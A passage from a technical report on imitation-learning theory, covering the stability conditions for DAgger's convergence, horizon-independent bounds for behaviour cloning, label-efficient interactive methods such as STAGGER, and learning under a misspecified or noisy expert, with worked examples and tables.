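Cheng and Boots compared two properties of a task. The first is α, the minimum curvature of the training loss, which determines how firmly the data hold the policy in place. The second, κ (β in their paper), measures how strongly the policy shifts the states. It is the most that the slope of the loss at a fixed policy can change when the policy doing the driving changes by one unit. Their stability constant is the ratio

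ρ = κ/α.

In the single-number example, α is 2 and κ is 2|b|, so ρ = |b|.

If ρ is below 1, the sequence of policies converges. For DAgger, the last policy's loss on its own states after N rounds is then at most

ε_local + (ρe^(1−ρ)G)²/(2α) × N^(−2(1−ρ)),

where G is the steepest slope of the loss. The term ε_local requires only that, for the states visited by any one policy, the policy class contains some policy with a loss no higher than ε_local. This is a weaker requirement than a small ε_N, which needs one policy to do well on the states from all rounds at once.

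The proof starts from the fact that the current policy minimises the average loss on all earlier batches, so the slope of that average is zero at the current policy. The new batch comes from different states, so the slope of its loss there can be nonzero, but it is at most κS, where S is the average distance between the current policy and the earlier ones. After n rounds the total loss has curvature of at least nα, so retraining moves the policy by at most ρS/n.

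Each round multiplies S by at most 1 − (1 − ρ)/n. When ρ is below 1, S therefore shrinks towards zero, and the steps become small fast enough for their sum to be finite, which guarantees convergence. The 1/n factor alone would not guarantee this, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit.

Convergence can still be very slow. With α = G = 1, the second term of the bound after 100 rounds is 0.0034 for ρ = 0.5 but 0.20 for ρ = 0.9. Reducing it tenfold takes 10 times as many rounds for ρ = 0.5 and 100,000 times as many for ρ = 0.9. Cheng and Boots also constructed a problem in which the loss falls no faster than this, so no analysis could prove a faster rate in general.

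Sampling adds a further error. If every round collects the same number of rollouts, m, the last policy keeps an error of order 1/m however long training continues, much like the error from trying to pick the best policy. Collecting more rollouts in later rounds removes the sampling error. For instance, if the number grows in proportion to the round number, round 100 needs 100 times as many rollouts as round 1.

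Their diverging example has two steps. The system starts in state 0, and the second state is the first action multiplied by ρ. The only cost is the squared difference between the second state and the second action. The expert always chooses an action equal to the current state, while the learner has to use the same number for both actions. Choosing 0 is optimal, with zero cost. With ρ = 10 and a starting policy of 1, retraining on all the data collected so far moves the learner to 10, 55, 220 and so on. The cost of a policy x is 81x², so it rises from 81 to about 3.9 million in three retrainings.

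A learner that starts at exactly 0 stays there. Cheng and Boots chose a nonzero start to represent the effect of finite numerical precision. Ordinary gradient descent on the true cost would solve the problem easily. DAgger's guarantee for the best policy in the sequence is of little use here, because the best policy is the initial one.

The aggregating learner can converge even when the ratio ρ is above 1, because ρ measures the strength of the feedback but not its direction. With b = −1.5, for example, ρ is 1.5 and the learner converges. In *Online Learning with Continuous Variations*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2019) discuss a property called monotonicity that accounts for direction, and point out that κ ≤ α is sufficient but not necessary for it. With a single parameter, monotonicity means that the slope of the loss on the policy's own states never falls as the parameter increases. In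 the example this slope is 2((1 − b)w − 1), so the condition holds for b = −1.5 and fails for b = 1.5.

### Policies that are optimal on their own states

The regret in the 2011 proof is called static regret, because it compares the learner with one fixed policy over all the rounds. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, argued for a stricter measure. Dynamic regret compares each policy with the best one for that round's states:

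dynamic regret = the sum over rounds of ℓ_i(learner_i) − min_π ℓ_i(π).

A car might have low static regret because it follows lanes well, but still be far from optimal at avoiding collisions. If average dynamic regret goes to zero, the policies become, on average, close to the best available for the situations they get into.

No algorithm can guarantee this against arbitrary losses. If the right answer in each round is a new random number between −10 and 10, past data do not help predict it. Imitation learning is easier because the loss function depends on the policy and stays the same if the policy does. Lee and colleagues showed that changing the policy by some amount changes the best policy for the states it reaches by at most ρ times that amount. They compare this to a pursuit in which the learner can catch its target when ρ is below 1, because the target then moves less than the learner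 does.

In that case, exactly one policy is optimal on its own states. Training on those states returns the same policy, so it is a fixed point of retraining. DAgger's average dynamic regret falls as 1/N when ρ is below 0.5, and more slowly, as N^(−2(1−ρ)), when ρ is between 0.5 and 1.

Cheng and colleagues proved that driving average dynamic regret to zero in such problems is equivalent to finding a fixed point. This is hard in general, because an algorithm that did it in time polynomial in the number of parameters would also efficiently solve a large class of equilibrium problems that have no known efficient solution. Cheng and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for the general case where κ exceeds α.

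Their analysis also shows that if ρ is below 1 and each round measures the loss exactly, training only on the latest batch multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most ρ each round. The total dynamic regret then stays below a constant however many rounds there are. For DAgger, which trains on the data from all rounds, the bound has this property only when ρ is below 0.5. So the reasons to keep old data are that samples are limited and that, on some tasks, training only on the latest batch makes the learner overshoot.

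But a fixed point is not necessarily a good policy. In the example with steering limited to between −5 and 5 and b = 1.5, the policies −5, −2 and 5 are each optimal, within the allowed range, on the states they visit. Policy 5 has zero dynamic regret but a loss of 12.25. Even a unique fixed point can be worse than another policy in the class. Retraining treats the visited states as given, so it cannot favour a route on which the expert is easier to copy. Ross and colleagues had noted a related difficulty, that the overall objective is not convex even if the loss in each state is, because the policy determines its own states.

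Statisticians study the same kind of loop in performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the data it is later used on, for example because people alter their behaviour to get a better decision. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls the fixed points of retraining performatively stable, and describes reinforcement learning as a case of the same problem. Its basic procedure, which collects data under the current model and then finds the best model for those data, corresponds to DAgger trained on only the latest batch.

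*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) studies retraining that also uses older data. Retraining on current data alone can fail once a stability ratio similar to ρ exceeds 1. Averaging over earlier rounds raises this threshold to about 1.155, and the best proven result uses only the last two rounds. The ratio measures sensitivity differently from Cheng and Boots's, so the threshold does not carry over to DAgger. But like the single-number example, the result supports the conclusion that old data can stabilise some loops that would otherwise diverge.

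### Making an unstable loop converge

The dynamics of the task largely determine κ, but the engineer can raise α. Cheng and Boots proposed adding a regularisation term with weight λ to the training loss. This raises the curvature to (1 + λ)α, so any λ above ρ − 1 guarantees convergence. One suitable term is the loss on the expert's demonstrations. For ρ = 1.5, the demonstrations need more than a third of the total weight.

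In the two-step example with ρ = 10, a weight of 19 on the demonstrations reduces the ratio to 0.5. The policies are then 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, approaching the optimum at 0. In general, the weighting also increases the bound on the last policy's loss by a factor of about 1 + λ, which matters little if the policy class can match the expert closely.

A term that pulls towards an arbitrary point can do more damage. In the single-number example with b = 1.5 and no limits on w, adding a penalty of w² makes retraining converge to a wrong answer. It settles at w = 2, where the expert's answer is 4.

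The alternative is to let the expert keep some control during data collection, so that the states depend less on the learner. Cheng and Boots analysed an expert that acts with a fixed probability q at every step, which multiplies their bound on κ by 1 − q^T. For ρ = 1.5 and T = 100, guaranteed convergence requires q to be at least 0.989, so the learner takes only about one action per rollout. At this q, the guarantee's penalty for the mismatch between shared and solo driving is at its maximum, so the bound is not useful for predicting how the learner drives alone.

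A much smaller amount of mixing may help in practice. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) trains a controller for a plasma, a gas of charged particles, by having each new policy copy the expert on the states the previous policy reached. It describes this as solving a fixed-point problem and mixes the expert into the rollouts to keep learning stable.

Lee and colleagues automated the choice of regularisation with Adaptive On-Policy Regularization, which estimates ρ during training by comparing how far the best response and the policy each move between rounds. It then makes small adjustments to the weight of a penalty on large policy parameters.

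Researchers tested adaptive regularisation in simulation with linear policies, choosing settings where the standard algorithms would struggle. The first task was to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. With a force of 2, DAgger performed about as well as the expert. With a force of 10, each wrong push had a larger effect, and DAgger's performance fluctuated from one round to the next. Adaptive regularisation reduced these fluctuations in most of ten trials with different starting angles.

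It also stabilized DAgger on a simulated two-legged walker whose motors were five times as strong as normal. On a one-legged hopper, the policies became more stable but travelled a shorter distance on average. These experiments show that DAgger can fail to converge in ordinary control tasks, and that greater stability can come with worse performance. They don't show how often DAgger fails to converge, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult settings.

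The theory also requires visited states to change smoothly with the policy. Lee and colleagues verified this condition for linear systems, but it can fail where the dynamics are discontinuous. It could plausibly fail for a walking robot, since a small change in a step can determine whether the robot's foot catches on an obstacle.

### Experts that change during training

Unlike the experts discussed so far, some experts change their labels for the same state as they learn. Examples are a person learning to operate a robot by remote control and a planning program learning how the robot moves. DAgger's dataset then contains old labels that the expert would no longer give.

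Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, bounded the effect of these outdated labels. They measured static regret against the final expert's labels, although the learner trained on the labels available at the time. The additional total regret is at most

4δ × the sum over rounds of the average distance between that round's labels and the final expert's,

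where δ is the largest possible distance between two actions. Suppose δ = 1 and the labels in round i are off by 1/i. The bound on the additional average regret is then about 0.21 after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 1,000. If the labels instead stayed off by 0.1 until the last round, the bound would remain near 0.4 however long training lasted.

Their bound on dynamic regret contains the same term and also requires a stability condition like the one above. Neither result requires the expert to improve, so if the expert settles on bad driving, the learner is guaranteed to copy it.

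Balakrishna and colleagues tested the approach with PETS, a controller that learns a model of the robot's dynamics and uses it to plan each action. The learner controlled the robot, and after the rollout PETS updated its model from the resulting data and then labelled the visited states. In simulated reaching and pushing tasks, the learner closely matched PETS's performance but needed slightly more data. The learned policy was also much faster to run, taking 0.29 seconds to evaluate on the reaching task compared with 24.77 seconds for PETS.

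The results were similar for a linear policy, which satisfies the convexity assumption, and for a small neural network, which does not. Each experiment had only three runs, and the other baselines were reinforcement learning algorithms. The results show that a learner can keep up with a changing expert, but without a comparison to a fixed expert, they don't show how much the outdated labels reduced the learner's performance.

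## Proofs that demonstrations alone can be enough

DAgger's theoretical advantage over behaviour cloning, a factor of T/μ in the number of rollouts, comes from comparing upper bounds for the two methods. The bound for cloning grows as T², but in 2024 Foster and colleagues proved that this is too high when the policy class Π contains the expert's policy and the policy shares its parameters across time steps, as a network does if it steers with the same weights throughout the drive. The number of demonstrations needed then grows at most in proportion to T. If the total cost of a rollout has a fixed ceiling, the number need not grow with T at all.

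### Counting bad drives instead of bad steps

The classical argument first bounds the cloned policy's error rate per step by about ln|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and then multiplies that rate by T². Each stage is tight for some task, but the two worst cases don't occur together.

Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at 1 per cent of the steps on 100-step drives. If the disagreements all fall on one drive in a hundred, perhaps a snowy one, the policy is wrong throughout that drive, but only 1 per cent of drives go badly. If they are spread evenly, one per drive, any drive could end in a crash. But then the policy would disagree with the expert on the first recorded drive, so a learner that fits its data would never choose it.

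The useful quantity is therefore the fraction of drives that contain any disagreement. Suppose every policy in Π is deterministic, and the learner discards each one that disagrees with a recorded action. A policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere on a fraction p of the expert's drives remains after n recorded drives with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). With a million policies and 1,000 recorded drives, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that any policy with p above 0.017 remains. This bound does not depend on the length of the drives.

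This limits disagreements on the expert's drives, but the goal is to limit them on the learner's own drives. If the learner and the expert agree at every step of a drive, that drive is equally likely whether the learner or the expert is driving, because the actions are the same and the road responds in the same way. The total probability of all such drives is therefore the same in both cases, so the probability of the remaining drives, those with at least one disagreement, must also be the same.

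The learner from the first table in this report, which errs with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers, illustrates the difference. For T = 100:

| | Expert drives | Learner drives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of disagreements | 1 | 37 |
| Chance of at least one disagreement | 63% | 63% |

The classical analysis needs an extra factor of T because the number of disagreements between the learner and the expert depends heavily on which of them chooses the actions. The new analysis uses the probability of at least one disagreement, which does not depend heavily on this choice, so it needs no extra factor for the change in visited states.

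Suppose a rollout's total cost ranges from 0 to R. Rollouts without a disagreement have the same cost under both policies, and a rollout with a disagreement adds at most R. The expected extra cost is therefore at most R times the chance of a disagreement, or 0.017R in the example.

### The bound for log loss

Real policies usually output probabilities, so Foster and colleagues analysed behaviour cloning with log loss, which is already a standard training loss. It adds up

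ln(1/π(a|s))

over every recorded state s and expert action a. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 at that step, and one that gives it 0.99 incurs 0.01.

Adding the log probabilities of the recorded actions over a drive gives the logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose that whole sequence of actions in the recorded states. The probability of the full trajectory also depends on what happens on the road after each action, but that factor is the same for every policy. Minimising log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most likely, so the learner estimates the expert's distribution over whole trajectories.

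Standard results on maximum likelihood bound the error of this estimate. They measure it by the squared Hellinger distance, which sums (√p − √q)² over all trajectories, where p and q are a trajectory's probabilities under the two policies. For a deterministic expert, the chance of a disagreement is at most four times this distance. Combining these facts gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

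Here π̂ is the cloned policy, |Π| the number of policies in the class and n the number of demonstrations. If a drive has a cost of 1 when it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, then R = 1. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the bound is 8 × 17.5/1,000 = 0.14, regardless of how long the drive lasts. If every step can have a cost of up to 1, then R = T and the bound is 0.14T, or 14 for T = 100. For the same numbers, the classical expression, T² ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, gives 175 even without its constant, which is more than the maximum possible cost of 100.

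The guarantee depends on error over whole trajectories, which can itself grow with T. Foster and colleagues show that if training falls short of the lowest achievable log loss by some amount per trajectory, the bound on extra cost rises by about R times that amount. A network that falls short by a fixed amount at every step has a shortfall per trajectory proportional to T. The paper contrasts log loss with a loss that counts disagreements, for which imperfect training brings back a factor of T. Much of the apparent difference comes from the units, because the shortfall is measured per trajectory for log loss and per step for the other loss. A policy class that does not contain the expert raises similar difficulties.

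### A limit that applies to interactive methods too

Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on growth of order T/n on every task with costs of up to 1 per step. This holds even for methods that query the expert in states the learner reaches, and even if the recovery cost is only 1 and the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to its actions.

Their proof uses a task with two states, two actions and two possible experts. Each rollout starts in one of the states and stays there. The experts act identically in the common state and differently in the rare one, where each wrong action costs 1. The two states might be ordinary days and icy days. If the chance of ice is 1/n, the learner sees no ice in n rollouts about 37 per cent of the time. It then has to guess what the expert would do, and the expected loss is at least about

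0.37 × 1/2 × T/n = 0.18T/n

for one of the two experts. Letting the learner drive does not help, because nothing it does produces ice. With only two policies and δ = 0.05, the upper bound for cloning is 35T/n, so the bounds match in how they grow but differ by a factor of nearly 200.

DAgger's bound therefore does not show a general advantage over cloning when data is measured in rollouts. But the theorem is about the worst case, and many tasks are unlike the icy road. On some of them, querying the expert could still greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed.

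### Policies that share nothing between time steps

The new bound depends on T through ln|Π| if longer drives require a larger policy class. Suppose a policy is a lookup table that assigns one of |A| actions to each of |S| states. Then ln|Π| is |S| ln|A| if the policy uses one table for the whole drive, but T|S| ln|A| if it uses a separate table for each time step. In the second case, with R = T, the bound is again of order T².

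To see why, suppose an expert makes 1,001 drives through a world with 50 states, and one drive is chosen at random as a test. A state in the test drive is new only if it appears in none of the other 1,000. Each state can be unique to at most one drive, so at most 50 of the 1,001 drives contain a state found nowhere else. The chance that the test drive contains an unfamiliar state is therefore at most 5 per cent, however long the drives are. With a separate table for each time step and T = 100, there are 5,000 combinations of state and time to learn, and every drive could contain several unfamiliar ones.

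This reconciles the new result with older ones. In 2020 Rajaraman and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is unavoidable for offline learning with a separate table for each step, while interactive methods can achieve order μT. Foster and colleagues found the same pattern for any policy class that shares no parameters between steps. A log-loss version of DAgger replaces the factor R in the cloning bound with μ, apart from logarithmic terms. Ignoring those terms, the bound is 50 times smaller when T = R = 100 and μ = 2.

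Forward training falls under this exception because it learns a separate policy for each step. Most practical systems do not, because virtually all experimental work on imitation learning uses policies that share parameters across time, according to Foster and colleagues.

### Experts who act at random

If the expert chooses at random between good routes, a disagreement is no longer a sign of error, since two runs of the same expert can disagree with each other. For such experts the bound on the extra cost becomes, up to constants,

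√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + R ln(n) ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices make the cost vary. For a deterministic expert σ² is zero. Otherwise the first term eventually dominates, and ten times as many demonstrations reduce it only about threefold.

Since σ² is at most R², the bound still doesn't depend on T when R = 1 and ln|Π| is fixed. But if each step can have a cost of up to 1, the number of demonstrations may have to grow as T², and Foster and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to interactive methods. The number needed drops to order T if no single action raises or lowers the expert's expected future cost by more than a constant.

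### Tests with longer and longer rollouts

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural-network experts at different horizons. Their tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. They gave the learner's network the same architecture as the expert's, which guaranteed that the policy class contained the expert's policy. They also rescaled rewards so that the expert's average total was 1 at every horizon.

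As the horizon T rose from 50 to 500, the gap between expert and clone stayed roughly the same on Walker2d and shrank slightly on BeamRider. With total reward fixed, the classical bound would allow the gap to grow tenfold. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer rollouts helped on BeamRider because each one contains more examples.

In two other tasks, the gap did grow with T. The growth was slight in a simple game where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, and clearer when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring more complex policies, and found that a rough measure of network complexity, based on the size of the weights, also grew. This is consistent with the theory, but it means that tasks can get harder with length in a way that fixed-horizon guarantees don't show.

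The experiments do not include DAgger, so they can't show whether expert labels on the learner's own states would have improved the results. They also provide little evidence that log loss itself is responsible, since squared error performed about as well on Walker2d and the lane-changing game.

### Paying by the label

All these comparisons count rollouts, and a fully labelled rollout contains T expert decisions. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue for counting labelled states instead, because labelling an entire rollout after the fact takes a lot of work. In the icy-road example, 99 of the 100 labels from an icy drive are redundant.

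Their algorithm, STAGGER (short for State-wise DAgger), asks for one label per rollout:

```
for i = 1, 2, ..., N:
    run learner_i for one rollout
    pick one visited state uniformly at random
    ask the expert for its action in that state
    update the learner with this label to get learner_(i+1)
return a controller that picks one learner_i at random
       and keeps to it for the whole rollout
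```

In the analysis, the update weights each policy in the class by the product of the probabilities it assigned to the expert's answers so far. A deterministic policy's weight therefore falls to zero after one wrong answer. At every step of a rollout, the learner draws a policy at random according to these weights and takes the action that policy chooses.

If the class contains a deterministic expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ the extra cost after N labels is at most

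μT(ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ))/N.

With T = R = 100, μ = 2, a million policies and δ = 0.05, STAGGER needs about 4,000 labels to bring this bound down to 1. For the same values, the elimination argument above gives about 1,700 drives for cloning with deterministic policies, which contain 170,000 labelled states. STAGGER would be cheaper even if each interactive label cost 40 times as much as a recorded one.

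More generally, let C be the price of an interactive label divided by the price of a recorded state-action pair. STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ, which is 50 in this example. Li and Zhang assume that C is at least 1, so the advantage disappears on a cliff road, where R/μ is close to 1.

The gain comes from the swapping argument in the 2011 proof. After N single labels, either method can reduce its per-step error rate to about ln|Π|/N on the states it trains on, but each disagreement worsens performance by at most μ for STAGGER and by up to R for cloning.

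Li and Zhang do not count the effort of running the policy. In the example, STAGGER needs 4,000 rollouts, more than twice the number of demonstrations that cloning needs, which matters if each rollout ties up a robot. The effort of labeling is also hard to measure. Li and Zhang note that a person who takes over and gives a short burst of corrections may need less effort than one who labels every state in it separately. STAGGER's advantage comes from comparing upper bounds, and the minimum number of labels that any method could need is still unknown for general tasks.

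### Starting from recordings

STAGGER begins with an untrained policy, but most projects already have some demonstrations. WARM-STAGGER discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Up to constants, its guarantee is the smaller of a cloning bound and a STAGGER bound. The cloning bound may contain a logarithm up to T times larger than in ordinary cloning, which Li and Zhang suspect is an artefact of the proof.

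They also constructed a version of the cliff road where the combination is far better than either method alone. The expert mostly drives along the edge and occasionally moves onto a safe slope. If the car takes a wrong action at the edge, it falls off the cliff and can't return. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where the car stays until the learner finds the one action that leads back to the road.

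The expert never visits the rest area, so cloning can avoid getting stuck there only by learning the right action in most of the slope's many states. STAGGER goes over the cliff early in most rollouts and learns little about the road beyond. WARM-STAGGER learns about the edge from recordings, so it reaches the slope, makes a mistake that takes it into the rest area, and queries the expert for the right action there.

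With S states, cloning needs on the order of S demonstrations and STAGGER on the order of TS labels. To match the expert with probability at least one half, WARM-STAGGER needs only about S/T demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and at most three questions. The example exaggerates the difficulty of starting without demonstrations, because the learner acts at random in every unlabelled state. A network that generalises from nearby states would probably stay on the road longer.

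### Results on simulated robots

Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated robots, Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, with T = 1,000 and ten runs per method. When all labels cost the same, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. Its advantage was smaller on Ant and Hopper, the easier tasks. When an interactive label cost twice as much as a recorded one, WARM-STAGGER with a suitable share of recordings performed best overall. These robots have continuous actions, which the theory does not cover.

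The setup favoured STAGGER by giving it more varied labels. The main cost comparison used 400 labels for Ant and Hopper and 1,200 for the other two robots. Cloning's labels came from consecutive states, so 400 of them covered less than half of one full-length demonstration. STAGGER's 400 labels came from 400 different rollouts of the learner. A version of cloning that drew single states from many demonstrations would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of labelling the learner's own states.

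Li and Zhang also tested TRAGGER, which labels every state in each rollout, as the original DAgger does. They proved that it needs no more rollouts than cloning, up to constants, even when mistakes are hard to correct. But per label, it did worse than STAGGER on the simulated robots and often worse than cloning. The gap was largest on Ant and HalfCheetah, where a rollout usually continues after the robot has failed and the expert must label all the remaining states. On Hopper and Walker2D, a fall ends the rollout, and TRAGGER performed closer to STAGGER. Li and Zhang suggest labelling a batch of states from each rollout, such as 50, as a compromise.

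Labelling whole rollouts can still be worthwhile if the policy already performs reasonably well. In a test of retrieving objects from clutter, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports a success rate of 66.7 per cent with 26,373 labels from the teacher's rollouts, and 87.8 per cent with the same number of labels on states the student had reached.

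## Proofs of when asking the expert still helps

The bound that Foster and colleagues proved for behaviour cloning requires that the policy class contain the expert's policy, that the demonstrations show the behaviour the learner should copy, and that the learner be able to match the expert's actions exactly. Many real tasks violate at least one of these conditions. Several papers since 2025 show how badly cloning can then fail, and whether it helps to ask the expert about the states the learner reaches.

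### A learner too weak to copy the expert

A small network may be unable to reproduce a larger one's choices, and a robot with worn joints may be unable to repeat a movement it could make when new. In these cases, called misspecified, the learner has to make some mistakes, and the training loss determines which ones.

In an invented example, the expert is deterministic, T = 100 and the class contains two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly on 99 per cent of drives. On the other 1 per cent, which are snowy, it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.1 at every step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.98 at every step of every drive.

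| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per drive | 2.30 | 2.02 |
| Drives with at least one disagreement | 1% | 87% |

Choosing by log loss selects B, which fails on most drives. Log loss adds up the loss at all 100 steps of a snowy drive, although a drive can fail only once. More data would not change the choice, because these are already the averages that the losses would converge to on a larger dataset.

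In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a policy by the squared Hellinger distance between its trajectories and the expert's. They proved that if the best policy in the class is at a distance Δ, log-loss cloning can end up at a distance of order TΔ, even with unlimited demonstrations. Cloning can do even worse if a policy gives some action zero probability, because a single demonstration of that action gives the policy an infinite loss, however good it is otherwise.

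A statistical method called ρ-estimation reduces the factor of T to a constant. (This ρ is unrelated to the stability ratio.) To compare two policies on a recorded drive, the method takes the ratio of the probabilities they give to the expert's whole sequence of actions and converts it to a score between −1 and 1. A snowy drive then counts against policy A by at most 1, while every ordinary drive counts about 0.47 in its favour, so A wins easily. However, the method has to find the policy with the best score against its strongest rival, and these scores don't split into a separate term for each step. Rohatgi and colleagues consider this impractical.

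Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, even for a simple class of policies that choose between two actions. The result doesn't rule out a factor such as √T. It also doesn't apply to a learner that can see the expert's probability for each action, as a student language model often can.

Labelling the learner's own states does not automatically help either. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that a factor of order T is unavoidable for any method that settles the policy for one time step before moving on to the next, including forward training. But their proof uses an extreme task, in which the best policy is only 2^(−T) from the expert. For T = 100 this distance is about 10^(−30), so multiplying it by 100 would make no noticeable difference. Whether other interactive methods can avoid the factor is an open question.

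### Practising where the learner can succeed

If some mistakes are unavoidable, the learner needs to find out which ones do little harm. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, argue that this takes practice in the environment, but not necessarily more questions to the expert. They build on inverse reinforcement learning, which alternates between looking for a reward function that scores the expert's demonstrations higher than the learner's rollouts and improving the learner on that reward by trial and error. Earlier versions started each practice run in a state from the demonstrations to avoid exploring the whole environment.

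For a weaker learner, much of this practice can be wasted. A humanoid robot might learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point but never get there. Another robot might bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch needed to insert it. In Ross and Bagnell's example of the two roads, practising on the short road is of little use to a learner that can't stay on it.

The algorithm GUITAR therefore also starts practice runs from states in other data, such as imperfect demonstrations or recordings of a robot playing with objects. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that the benefit depends on how well these added states cover those visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. In their simulated control and locomotion tasks, data with better coverage gave better results. But the engineer doesn't know that policy in advance and has to guess which data will cover the states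 it visits.

In principle, the learner doesn't need practice if it already knows how the environment responds to its actions. Another of their algorithms, STILE, then picks the policy whose visited states and actions best match the demonstrations. Apart from sampling error, its shortfall is at most about 3T times the smallest mismatch that any policy in the class can achieve, or about 3 when T = 100 and that mismatch is 0.01. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information, but Espinosa-Dice and colleagues don't claim that STILE is fast enough to use.

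### Learning what actions are worth

The algorithm OVI queries the expert but doesn't try to reproduce its answers exactly. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) designed it in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* for learners that can represent the expert's value function but may not be able to represent its policy. The value function is AggreVaTe's cost-to-go with the sign reversed, so it measures reward instead of cost.

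Value functions can be much simpler than policies. Suppose a car can pass a traffic cone equally well on either side, and the expert picks a side by habit. A policy that copies the expert has to learn the habit, but the value function is the same for both sides. Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which the expert's choices depend on irrelevant details of its observations. Any policy class that covers all the experts must be exponentially large, but a two-dimensional class of value functions is enough.

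AggreVaTe needs someone to measure costs. OVI sees only the expert's actions, and it learns one time step at a time, as forward training does:

```
for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    run the policies already learned for steps 1 to t-1,
        many times, and collect the states reached at step t
    ask the expert for its action in each of these states
    start with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random
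    repeat K times:
        find the value function in the class that most favours
            the expert's actions over the current policy's
        shift the policy towards actions which that function rates highly
    the policy for step t is the average of the K policies
```

As in AggreVaTe's analysis, the learner's total shortfall is the difference in value between the expert's action and the learner's, summed over the steps of the learner's rollouts. OVI is not given the true value function, only a class of functions that contains it. If the learner's actions are nearly as good as the expert's under every function in the class, they are also nearly as good under the true one.

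The number of queries therefore depends on the size of the value class, not the size of any policy class, but it is still enormous. If the total reward is bounded by a constant, the bound for a shortfall of ε is of order T⁵/ε⁴, and T⁵ alone is 10 billion for T = 100. A variant reduces the expert queries to order T³/ε² but needs as many rollouts as before.

Viano and colleagues prove that a learner with the same value class can't, in general, succeed with demonstrations alone. Their smallest example has two steps, three states and two candidate value functions. At the first step two actions are equally good, and the expert always takes the same one. A learner that derives its policy only from values can't distinguish them, so half the time it takes the other action and reaches a state that no demonstration contains. There it has to guess which candidate is right. Even with unlimited demonstrations,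 its expected loss is at least 1/4. If the learner could ask the expert once in that state, it would know which candidate is right.

Behaviour cloning can solve this example by copying the demonstrated action. The general proof therefore uses many starting states, each with its own arbitrary choice, so that cloning needs demonstrations from almost all of them. Any offline method then needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even though there are still only two candidate value functions. The difficulty disappears if the demonstrations already cover the states the learner might reach.

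Even a method that can query the expert can still need many rollouts if it knows only the reward function, because the reward function specifies which states are good but not which actions lead to them. Viano and colleagues give two-step tasks where a learner that knows the reward exactly needs a number of rollouts proportional to the number of states.

They also tested OVI on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning. The learners also had two hidden layers, with between 2 and 64 units in each. Cloning received 10 expert trajectories, while DAgger and OVI received 10 rounds of labels on their own rollouts. Each result is an average over 50 runs. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the network shrank, while OVI had the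 best results across the range and still performed well with 2 units per layer. SPOIL, an offline method that also learns values, generally got worse faster than OVI.

DAgger also asked the expert about the learner's own states, so its decline suggests that a weak learner gains from how OVI uses the expert's answers, and not only from which states it asks about. However, the theorem does not cover the version of OVI in these tests, which learned one policy for all time steps. Network width is also a rough proxy for misspecification, since a narrow network may be able to represent a good policy but be harder to train.

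In a separate artificial task with many equally good experts, OVI's reward approached the expert's faster than DAgger's did, but its trajectories never became more like the expert's. That difference would be a drawback on a road where other drivers expect cars to pass the cone on a particular side.

### An expert who sometimes slips

The proofs so far assume that the learner should copy whatever the expert does. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who intends to follow a good policy π* but makes random slips. At each step its action comes from

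π_η(a|s) = (1 − η)π*(a|s) + ην(a|s),

where η is the noise level and ν the distribution of the slips. The goal is to perform as well as π*.

A slip during a demonstration produces a wrong label and also moves the car, so the rest of the recording comes from a different situation. With 5 per cent noise and T = 100, only about one recorded drive in 169 contains no slip. This does little harm on a road where the driver can soon correct the error. But if every slip takes the car somewhere unrelated to the intended route, only the recordings without a slip show how the intended drive ends.

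For a deterministic π* and known noise, a version of log-loss cloning that allows for the slips has the guarantee

squared Hellinger distance ≤ constant × (1 + η)(1 − η)^(−(T+2)) × ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where the distance is between the trajectories of the learned policy and those of π*. The number of demonstrations needed therefore grows exponentially with T. If the learner drives and the noisy expert only labels the states, slips affect the labels but not the car. The corresponding factor is then (1 + η)(1 − η)^(−2), which does not depend on T. The table leaves out the factor 1 + η, which is the same in both cases.

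| Noise (η) | Horizon (T) | Recordings without a slip | Factor when the expert drives | Factor when the learner drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 2.8 | 1.02 |
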